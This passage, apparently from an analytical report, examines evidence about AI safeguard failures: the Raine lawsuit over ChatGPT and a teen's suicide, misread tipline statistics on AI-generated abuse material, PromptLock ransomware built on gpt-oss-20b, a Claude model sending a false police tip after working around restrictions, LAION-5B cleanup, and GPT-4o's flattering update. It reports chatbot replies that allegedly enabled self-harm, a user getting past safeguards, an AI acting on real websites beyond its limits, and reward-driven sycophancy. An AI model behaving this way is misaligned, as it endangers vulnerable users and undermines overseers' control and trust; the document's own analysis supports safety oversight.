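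The family nevertheless calls this explanation a "distraction". Their lawyers argue in the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI deliberately removed a stricter rule. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to decline requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a set of rules for its models' behaviour. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT was to offer support and crisis resources to people in distress, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and moved it to a section on taking extra care.

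This account is partly convincing, because the changes do explain why ChatGPT kept talking. But the family reads the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, while the passage they quote covers only certain content. A teenager who writes that he feels hopeless is not obviously asking for that content. There are also reasonable arguments against answering such a message with a flat refusal. The clinicians whose advice the family cites recommended that the chatbot instead reply immediately that it is not human and that the user should contact someone they trust or a helpline.

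The February 2025 rules still said that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". If the excerpts are representative of the exchanges they come from, several replies broke the rules then in force, so a safeguard failed even by OpenAI's own standard, whether or not the older standard was better.

The full log could help decide between the two explanations. A researcher could take every message in which Adam mentioned self-harm, note how far into a conversation it came, and check whether the reply directed him to help. If the share of replies that did so fell from, say, 90 percent in the opening messages to 30 percent after 200 messages, that would fit OpenAI's explanation. A share of 30 percent from the start would fit the explanation of the family, who allege that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange. Excerpts can't settle this, because whoever chose them also chose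 which part of each conversation to show.

### OpenAI's defence

In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Even if this is true, a safeguard could still have failed, because a few dangerous replies can outweigh a hundred good ones. If ChatGPT gave each referral in reply to a different flagged message, a little over a quarter of the 377 flagged messages would have received one. This comparison is rough, because the two sides may have counted differently.

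The family also cites a misleading count. Its lawyers write that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. But ChatGPT refers Americans in crisis to a suicide and crisis hotline, so if the lawyers counted every use of the word, some of those mentions came from the safeguard working as intended.

OpenAI also argued that Adam broke its terms of use by getting around its safety features, as reported in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. Futurism quotes the filing, in which OpenAI attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

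This argument is mainly about who was responsible. A safeguard has still failed if a 16-year-old can talk his way past it, and the failure is worse if doing so takes little effort. The family alleges that it took him little effort because ChatGPT had suggested the pretext he used. They also allege that its memory feature had recorded his age, which would make it harder to call his use unforeseeable.

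### Did the failure cause the death?

The family's lawyers argue that ChatGPT's defects were a "substantial factor" in Adam's death, which doesn't require them to prove that it was the only cause. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information that he used, and that it discouraged him from confiding in his mother. His last exchange with ChatGPT took place hours before his mother found him. The family reports that his use rose from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March. One of their lawyers told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift the blame.

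Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that the full chat history shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company points out that Adam described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. The family's complaint supports this, quoting him as saying they began when he was about 11. OpenAI also cites his statements that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

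I think both arguments have some merit. A chatbot can still harm someone who is already at risk, and may be most likely to harm such a person. But his earlier history makes it harder to know what would have happened if the safeguards had worked. He might have told his mother, or found the same information elsewhere, or survived that spring and got help later. We can't tell from the log, because it records only the conversations that took place.

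The increase in Adam's use of ChatGPT is ambiguous for a similar reason. He may have got worse because he used it more, used it more because he was getting worse, or both. The chat logs would look much the same in each case.

A conversation about suicide before a death doesn't by itself show that the chatbot contributed to the death. In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and died anyway. With so many users, there would be many such logs even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. The Raines' case is stronger because of what ChatGPT's replies to Adam contained. To decide whether those replies contributed to his death, a court would need evidence from outside the log, such as medical records, testimony from people who knew him, and expert opinion on how such replies affect a teenager in crisis.

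A court could therefore find that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death even if its safeguards failed. An outside monitor needs to show only that a safeguard failed, which is much easier to prove than the cause of a death.

### The limits of logs

Families and police usually see a chat log only after something terrible has happened, and only if they can get into the device or account. Nobody publishes the conversations in which a safeguard failed but the user was fine, or in which it worked and the user got help. Lawsuits therefore can't show how often safeguards fail, even when each one cites thousands of messages.

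A chat log is also reliable evidence only of what each side wrote. It proves that Adam told ChatGPT he had reached out to people, but not that he had done so or how they responded. The same limit applies to any statement in the log that helps the family's case.

OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, so most outsiders have seen only passages that one side or the other selected. In a 17 December 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that the family wanted only some of the transcripts to stay sealed and that the company would follow the court's decision. Until the full text is public, readers can't check the claim about 100 referrals or see the family's excerpts in context.

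OpenAI's own filing makes forgery unlikely in the Raines' case, but logs in other cases may not be genuine. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser and take a convincing screenshot. A full export of the account, preserved as carefully as any other digital evidence, is better, but the best check is to compare it with the provider's copy. If the provider denies that a conversation took place, an outsider may need a court order to find out whether it did.

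The provider's copy can also contain information that the user never sees, such as the exact model version, any hidden instructions, and the classifier scores at the time. The provider decides how long to keep this information. Users can delete their own conversations too, and a teenager might do so to hide them from his parents.

### The case in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT's safeguards failed Adam Raine or such a failure caused his death. On 30 January, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that similar California lawsuits against OpenAI, apparently including the Raines', be coordinated. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and adds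 that they were on hold until a trial judge took over.

Coordination lets the families share discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other. OpenAI's internal records could come out then, including any classifier scores from the time. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts emerged in court.

The most useful ruling on logs came in a different lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in April 2026 by a woman who feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April, about a week after she sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Unlike the Raines, who could search their son's devices, she had no access to the man's account. The order shows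 that a court can get a provider's logs to an outsider quickly and before anyone has died, at least when somebody may be in danger.

Other rulings have decided only whether cases may continue. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, before the Raines sued, a judge had let most claims in a lawsuit against Character.AI, another chatbot company, go forward. In April 2026, OpenAI also failed to stop a federal lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and himself after long use of ChatGPT, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Judges don't normally decide at this stage whether the allegations are true, so neither ruling is a finding that a safeguard failed.

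A pending case in Florida could make internal flags more important. A woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument would be harder to defend if the company's classifiers flagged his messages. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she is also contesting OpenAI's argument that the First Amendment shields it from the lawsuit.

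*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 and that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. The states' complaints share the same lawyers and long identical passages, so they shouldn't count as eight independent investigations. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that also represents the Raines, announced three new cases in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Each log from these cases could be independent evidence about the safeguards, provided the court sees the whole conversation.

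## Two misread alarms and one missed failure

Adam Raine's chat log showed who had written what, and on which service. Most alarms about AI models start with much less evidence. In July 2025, people mistook a jump in reports to an American tipline for a surge in AI-generated abuse images, although most of the reports concerned material that no AI had made. A month later, a security company announced that it had found ransomware running on an OpenAI model, but the program was a university experiment. Outside monitors missed a real failure in July 2026, when a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The public learned of it only when Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed it in October.

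### What the tipline counted

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. US companies must report such material when they become aware of it, and companies filed more than 99 percent of the 21.3 million reports in 2025. The form has a single checkbox for AI, labelled "Generative AI". NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives these yearly counts of AI-related reports:

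| Year | AI-related reports | Filed by Amazon AI Services |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 | Not given |
| 2024 | 67,000 | Not given |
| 2025 | 1.5 million | 1.1 million |

Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (2026) explains how people came to misread the count. In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". The next day it published a correction, quoted in Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, saying that the figure also covered attempts to create such material. The corrected version was still wrong about most of the reports. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them, and Bloomberg found in January 2026 that all of these came from checks of Amazon's AI training data.

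Amazon compares the files it has collected for training with hashes of known CSAM. A match suggests that the collection contains a copy of an existing picture of a real victim. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, so at least 78 percent of the reports behind the headline did not involve a model's output. For the whole year, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* puts Amazon's share at more than 1.1 million of 1.5 million reports, or about 73 percent.

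Amazon was filing reports because it was trying to keep abuse images out of its models, but someone who read only the July story could have concluded that those models were unusually dangerous. The company told reporters it knew of no case in which its models had generated CSAM, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

### Why nobody could act on Amazon's reports

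A useful report gives the police leads, usually details of the user, the picture itself and a possible location. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports contained neither the files nor their hashes, so NCMEC's analysts couldn't look at the pictures, identify the children or ask websites to take the pictures down. Fallon McNulty, who heads the CyberTipline, called the reports "inactionable" because Amazon wouldn't say where it had found the material.

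Amazon answered that these checks can't provide as much detail as its tools for consumers. That is partly true, since a picture collected from the public web has no customer account attached. But Amazon could have passed on more than it did. The scanning software must have had the file and its hash when it found the match, and Amazon presumably kept some record of where it collected its data.

Many of the matches were also wrong. Amazon said it had deliberately set its scanner to be over-inclusive, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". Scanners of this kind can use perceptual hashes, which are similar for similar pictures, and count two pictures as a match if their hashes are close enough. A looser limit catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures. If a company scans five billion pictures, of which 10,000 show known abuse, and the scanner wrongly matches only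 one innocent picture in 50,000, it will produce about 100,000 false matches, ten for every real one. Amazon has not published its own figures. Some of its matches were probably real, since researchers had already found abuse images in the public collection LAION-5B.

Pfefferkorn blames both organisations for the confusion. NCMEC's technical instructions define the AI label to mean that a file is believed to contain AI-generated content, but by February 2025 NCMEC knew that companies were using the label for other things. Amazon could have explained its reports in a few sentences. Its AI division's reports rose from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day, which was reason enough for somebody to ask why. By the time McNulty said "This is really an outlier," as quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), the misreading was six months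 old and had appeared in the press release for a Senate bill.

NCMEC has since reported that Amazon's submissions improved in early 2026. NCMEC is also rebuilding its reporting system over several years so that companies can describe AI's role in a case more precisely.

### The other 400,000 reports

Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain for 2025. A later version of the same page, NCMEC's *Generative AI*, gives only this lower number. Few of these reports clearly concern something a model produced, as the breakdown by category shows.

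| What the report concerns | Number | Does it show that a model produced CSAM? |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000+ | No |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000+ | Yes, if the report is accurate |
| Users uploading a file and typing a request for CSAM | 30,000+ | Not by itself, because the model may have refused |
| Users putting a CSAM file into an AI tool without a typed request | 145,000+ | Unclear |
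| Other exploitation involving AI, such as chats | 3,000+ | Usually not |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to know what | 133,000+ | Unknown |

These add up to about 330,000, which leaves roughly 70,000 reports without a category.

NCMEC also gives a total of 182,000 reports about people "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made abuse material, the sum of the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000. If a user asks for an illegal picture and the service refuses and reports him, the safeguard has worked, but the total counts that report the same as one about a picture the service generated. Only the 7,000, less than 2 percent of the 400,000, clearly concern finished material, and a person who possesses a picture may have got it from somebody else's model.

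The number of AI-generated files may still be much higher than 7,000, because one report can contain many. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. Companies had labelled only about 11,000, although they had been able to do so on the form since October 2023. Companies also made the opposite error, as when Amazon ticked the AI box on a huge number of reports about real photographs.

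In November 2026 the research institute Childlight compared the 400,000 with the 4,700 reports of 2023. International Business Times UK published the result under the headline *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026). The arithmetic is right, since 400,000 is about 85 times 4,700, and leaving out Amazon's reports makes this a much fairer comparison than the one in 2025. The increase would be about 31,800 percent with Amazon's reports and about 3,800 percent with the 182,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) rightly warns that the reports don't represent unique victims or images, and that many don't establish what part AI played.

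In January, Pfefferkorn wrote that there "never was a massive increase" in AI-generated CSAM, which probably goes too far the other way. Companies other than Amazon, together with the public, filed about 105,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, which implies about 295,000 in the second half. There were 67,000 in all of 2024, some of which may have been Amazon's. OpenAI alone filed 75,000 in the first half of 2025, so a few companies' checks could explain much of this rise too. The IWF's analysts assess images themselves, and their count of AI-generated ones also rose sharply in the first half of 2026, which is better evidence that the problem is growing.

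The CyberTipline's total mostly measures how hard companies look and what they choose to report. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, which develops free safety software, makes this point about hotline figures in general. It predicts that reports will rise as more companies get detection tools, even if the amount of abuse stays the same. Just over 300 companies filed reports in 2025, and five of them filed more than three quarters of the total. A provider that files very few reports may have excellent safeguards, or it may not be checking.

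### OpenAI's classifier for new abuse images

A newly made image won't match the hash of any known image, so companies need another way to find it. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether a previously unseen image is CSAM. NCMEC helped to train and test it on restricted material from past cases. OpenAI offers it free to organisations it approves, which must be able to review the flagged images and report them to NCMEC's tipline.

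It also gives a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-generated. A company could use that signal to label a report based on the image rather than on which department found it. This might have prevented the confusion over Amazon's reports, but the signal would not identify the model that made the image.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that reviewers at fal, an early tester of the classifier, confirmed 72 percent of its high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which is its precision there. It also reports that one in four flagged cases at invideo AI led to a ban, but this rate doesn't measure precision, because a company may have its own rules about when to ban someone.

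OpenAI also estimated from images uploaded by users that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool and find about as many abusive ones. It added that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, which follows from the first estimate. If 52 flags contain as many abusive images as 100 did before, precision, the share of flagged images that show abuse, has risen by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. These figures don't give the precision itself, which could have gone from 5 percent to 10 or from 40 percent to 77.

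A flag from the classifier, like a fingerprint match, is less reliable where abusive images are rare. If the classifier found 90 percent of abusive images and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of all others, 99.9 percent of its flags would be correct in a test with equal numbers of each, but only about 8 percent would be correct on a service where one image in 10,000 is abusive. A company that planned its staffing around the test result would have far too few reviewers.

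The classifier's model card, a document describing how OpenAI built and tested it, includes a warning about this difference, according to ROOST. The card also reports weaker results for the youngest children, and OpenAI had not yet tested the classifier on video. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point to a large racial gap in the figures. The main signal caught 61.3 percent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other groups. If companies came to rely on this tool, the tipline's figures would undercount the abuse of Black children. Other developers don't publish such figures, so outsiders can't tell whether their tools are better.

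### PromptLock: the right model and the wrong suspects

On 26 August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced the "first known AI-powered ransomware", which it named PromptLock. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand money to release them. PromptLock contained instructions for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released three weeks earlier, and ran the code the model wrote in reply. ESET said that it had not seen PromptLock in an actual attack, and that the program looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work. The payment address in the program seemed to belong to Bitcoin's anonymous inventor, so whoever wrote it probably did not expect to be paid.

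ESET had found the files on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to check, and where security companies look for new threats. Researchers at New York University had uploaded them while testing a prototype for their study *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz and colleagues, 2025). Nothing in the files showed that they came from a university. On 3 September, ESET updated its announcement to say that academic researchers had contacted it, and that their prototype closely resembled PromptLock. ESET said this supported its view that the program was a proof of concept, but it still considered the files the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

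ESET's claims therefore held up fairly well. It had named the right model and had never claimed that criminals were using the program. But most ransomware comes from criminals, and security companies normally announce a discovery because they have found a threat, so readers could easily take the announcement as news of a crime. A line in the files naming the university might have prevented this misreading, although criminals could add the same line to their own files.

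The attribution to gpt-oss-20b was better supported than a caption under a picture, because the program needed the model's name to call it. Anyone with the file could also send the same instructions to a copy of the model and see whether it wrote similar code. If it did, the attribution would rise to "replicated". OpenAI could not have confirmed the attribution from its logs, since people run open-weight models on their own computers. The people who wrote the program came forward within days.

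The model's name didn't show who had written the program or why. It also didn't show that OpenAI's hosted service had failed, because the program didn't use that service. The safeguard that could have stopped PromptLock was the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. The New York University study is much better evidence about whether that training worked than ESET's discovery, because the researchers documented their tests and found that open-weight models would write working parts of ransomware. Anyone who dismissed PromptLock as a false alarm after learning its origin would have missed this evidence.

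### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the tip that Philadelphia received in July 2026. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. These cases all occurred during Anthropic's own testing or internal use, so no customer had asked Claude to contact the police.

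In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Fortune, the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The attribution reached the grade "confirmed by the provider" without any help from an outside monitor. The police had received the output in July, but a tip form collects only text and whatever the sender chooses to add about himself. Police also get plenty of worthless tips. Treating this one as spam was probably right for the murder investigation, and it left nobody with a reason to ask where the tip had come from. The website's records might have shown which network had sent it, if someone had looked.

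Anthropic's admission is credible because it was against the company's interest, but the case is limited evidence about the Claude that customers use. The tip didn't come through the public service, so the route premise is false in its usual sense. The relevant safeguard was whatever should have kept the company's own Claude from acting on strangers' websites. Anthropic responded by cutting off internet access, which suggests at least some evaluations had lacked a firm barrier of this kind. The harm was small this time, but a more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

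### How much silence proves

For more than two months, a search of news stories and incident databases for this failure would presumably have found nothing. Finding nothing is more reassuring when recipients are more likely to recognise a harmful output as a model's and report it publicly. If each recipient does so with probability r, independently of the others, the probability that nobody reports any of n harmful outputs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The values of r in this table are invented.

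| Where the outputs appear | r | Harmful outputs | Probability of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In anonymous web forms | 0.1% | 100 | about 90% |
| Under a chatbot's own name, in public | 5% | 100 | about 0.6% |

With the web forms, silence is almost as likely after a hundred failures as after none, so it should hardly change anyone's opinion of the model. A hundred failures from the public account would almost certainly have produced at least one report, so silence there would be good evidence that they hadn't happened. @Grok posted its pictures publicly on X, which is one reason people noticed them so soon.

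The same reasoning applies to the tipline, where the probability of a report changed between the totals people were comparing. Amazon began reporting far more matches in its training data, which raised the count by hundreds of thousands without any additional model output. A rising count is evidence of more failures only if the reports concern model outputs and reporting has stayed about the same. PromptLock did involve model output, since a model was writing the code, but no one could tell from its name whether anyone had been attacked.

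When recipients can't recognise a model's output, the provider may be the only one able to find the failure, as Anthropic was. Outsiders then depend on the provider to search its records and publish what it finds. A company that does this will appear to have more failures than one that never looks, much as Amazon appeared to have a worse problem than companies that didn't check their training data.

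## How field findings reach training: LAION-5B and ChatGPT

Anthropic responded to the false Philadelphia tip by cutting its tests off from the internet, but did not change the model. To change what a model tends to produce, a developer usually has to change the training data or the training itself. Reports from the field have led to both. Abuse images made with versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion led a Stanford researcher to examine LAION-5B, a public training set, which its makers then withdrew and cleaned. Complaints about a flattering version of ChatGPT led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days and add tests to its release process.

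### How Thiel searched LAION-5B

In June 2023, *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child safety non-profit Thorn, warned that people were using open-source image generators to make CSAM. David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist, began to examine the data behind these generators that September, after a tip. According to Fortune (2023), another researcher had seen suspicious keywords in the image descriptions of a public dataset. Thiel says in Hendrix's interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023) that the source of the tip had been unable to get anyone to act. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had also been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April.

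LAION-5B comes from LAION, a German non-profit. It has about 5.85 billion entries, each with a link to a picture on the web, a caption, and an estimate of how likely the picture is to be sexual or otherwise unsafe. It contains no pictures, so anyone who trains a model on it has to download them from the links. Thiel's search worked roughly like this:

1. Choose the entries most likely to be illegal, using LAION's own estimates and the captions.
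2. Send their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each picture and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images.
3. Pass the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which has permission to view such material and can rule out false matches.
4. Find the "nearest neighbours" of each confirmed match. The dataset represents every picture as a list of numbers, and pictures of similar things have similar lists. Send these neighbours to PhotoDNA too.
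5. Run pictures that PhotoDNA doesn't recognise through a Thorn classifier for new abuse images, and have C3P check the highest scores.
6. Compare the exact hashes in the dataset with a list from NCMEC, the American tipline.

The researchers never viewed the abuse images. They needed the nearest neighbours because PhotoDNA accepted only about five links a second by default, so checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years. In one segment, 27 matches led to 2,773 new candidates, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.

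*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported the results on 20 December. According to 404 Media, the search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside checks validated 1,008. It covered about 32 million entries, or half a percent of the dataset. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) quotes the researchers as calling the count "a significant undercount". About 30 percent of the links they tried were already dead. If links to abuse images had died at the same rate, the 1,008 validated instances would correspond to about 1,440 when the dataset was new (1,008/0.7). Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

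He could do this work only because LAION had published its dataset. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they learn what it contains only when a company reports on itself, as Amazon did to a limited extent in its reports to NCMEC.

### Withdrawal and cleaning

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December. LAION (2024) complains that it heard about the findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint seems fair, because LAION acted as soon as it knew and would probably have withdrawn the dataset earlier if warned earlier. The researchers could have warned it without handing over any illegal links. They had reported the links to NCMEC and C3P, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, but those bodies can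 ask websites to remove pictures and have no control over a dataset.

Deleting the links was hard because the sites that store such datasets keep a public record of every change. An update that removed a few thousand illegal links would also publish a list of them. Thiel told Hendrix that he had been more optimistic about a simple clean-up before he ran into this problem.

LAION responded by deleting the illegal links along with many other entries, to conceal which ones were illegal. The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared on 30 August 2024. It leaves out about 65 million entries that LAION's software had rated as almost certainly unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. Only 2,236 entries had matched a list of known or suspected abuse material. Anyone with an old copy can now remove everything missing from the new version without learning which entries were illegal.

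LAION found the 2,236 links without opening any of them, by comparing its links and hashes of the linked pictures with lists from three sources. It had computed the hashes in 2023 to detect whether anyone replaced the picture behind a link.

| Source of the list | Unique hashes | Matching entries |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |

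The matches add up to more than 2,236 because the lists overlap. At least 1,089 entries (2,236 − 18 − 1,129) matched only Stanford's list, so LAION would have missed nearly half of the 2,236 if it had relied only on the two hotlines' lists. One likely reason is that exact hashes miss resized or compressed copies, which PhotoDNA can often still find.

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound and uses it to dismiss estimates of many thousands. It is an upper bound on how many of the matched links still lead to known abuse images, since many of the links are probably dead. But matching can't find a picture that no hotline has seen, or an altered copy that isn't on any of the lists, so the dataset could have contained more than 2,236 CSAM images.

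### Why old copies of the model stayed the same

Cleaning a dataset has no effect on a model already trained on it. During training, each picture slightly changes the model's weights, and the finished file contains the weights but not the pictures. Suppose a "model" is just the average of 2, 4 and 12, which is 6. Deleting the 12 from the list doesn't change the stored 6 to a 3. Someone has to recalculate the average, and everyone who copied the 6 has to replace it.

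Few people replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway had trained on LAION-5B data. By August 2024, eight months after Thiel's report, it was the most popular image generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with more than six million downloads in a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). It disappeared from the site just after the article's writers asked Hugging Face why it hosted the model, and they took the removal as a response to their questions. Hugging Face denied having removed it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed the model and described this as a planned deprecation, so it is uncertain how much the outside pressure mattered.

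The model was still on another site, Civitai, along with hundreds of derivatives. Removing it from every site would still leave copies on people's computers, and some people share their copies again. When Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, its users organised to save them, and 404 Media found about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) point out that many older models trained on unfiltered data remain easy to get.

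Retraining Stable Diffusion 1.5 without the illegal pictures might not have changed its output much, because a model can combine things it has learned separately, and this one had learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography. The Stanford report cautioned that the abuse images had not necessarily changed the model's output drastically, as 404 Media noted when the cleaned dataset appeared. The harm to the children in those pictures is enough reason to remove them, whatever the effect on the model.

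A stricter proposal is to remove all pictures of children from the training data. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested this using pictures of a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for abuse material. The best of more than 20 automatic detectors found 94 percent of the children, a rate that would leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions. Models trained on the filtered data could still produce the test picture with a few more attempts, and further training completely undid the protection even when the filtering was perfect. Filtering therefore gave limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight models, which users can train further.

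Stability AI paid for the computing power behind Stable Diffusion 1.5 and released the later versions itself. It told IEEE Spectrum that it had used filtered data for the later versions, but didn't say whether Thiel's findings influenced that decision. The documented change is to the dataset, and the evidence for any effect on a particular model is limited to what a company says.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

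ChatGPT is a hosted model, so OpenAI could replace a faulty version for everyone at once. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed* quotes Altman's announcement that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users found that it praised almost anything they wrote. It reassured some who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. The software developer Simon Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make serious decisions based on advice that was only meant to make them feel good.

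Altman acknowledged the problem that Sunday. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the earlier version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause. In the last stage of training, the model writes several replies to a request, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

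To illustrate how this can happen with invented numbers, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 on users' ratings.

| Weight of main signal | Weight of user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

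The honest reply scores higher until the ratings make up about 43 percent of the total, and beyond that point training rewards flattery. Several small changes can each look harmless when tested separately but together push the total past such a point. OpenAI thinks something similar happened, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and newer data.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automatic tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured flattery. A small group of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it, but OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to get good ratings of that kind. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and the company overruled them. It has since promised to make flattery tests part of the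 release process, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the numbers look good, and to consider a trial phase for volunteers. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what flattery tests would have shown if the company had run them.

The influence of outsiders is hard to separate from that of internal data. Casper and colleagues attribute the rollback to outside evaluation, while OpenAI describes two days of monitoring "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback". Both may have contributed, since the complaints were public and Altman was answering them. OpenAI would probably have noticed the problem eventually without the publicity, but it had not recognized it from its ratings alone before release. Users give a thumbs-up based on how they feel about one reply at that moment, whereas the people who posted screenshots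 were judging whether ChatGPT should have said such a thing at all.

### The October 2025 retraining

OpenAI's next large correction concerned people in distress. On 2 September 2025, a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a plan for the next 120 days, including parental controls and sending sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before replying. A retrained default model followed on 3 October.

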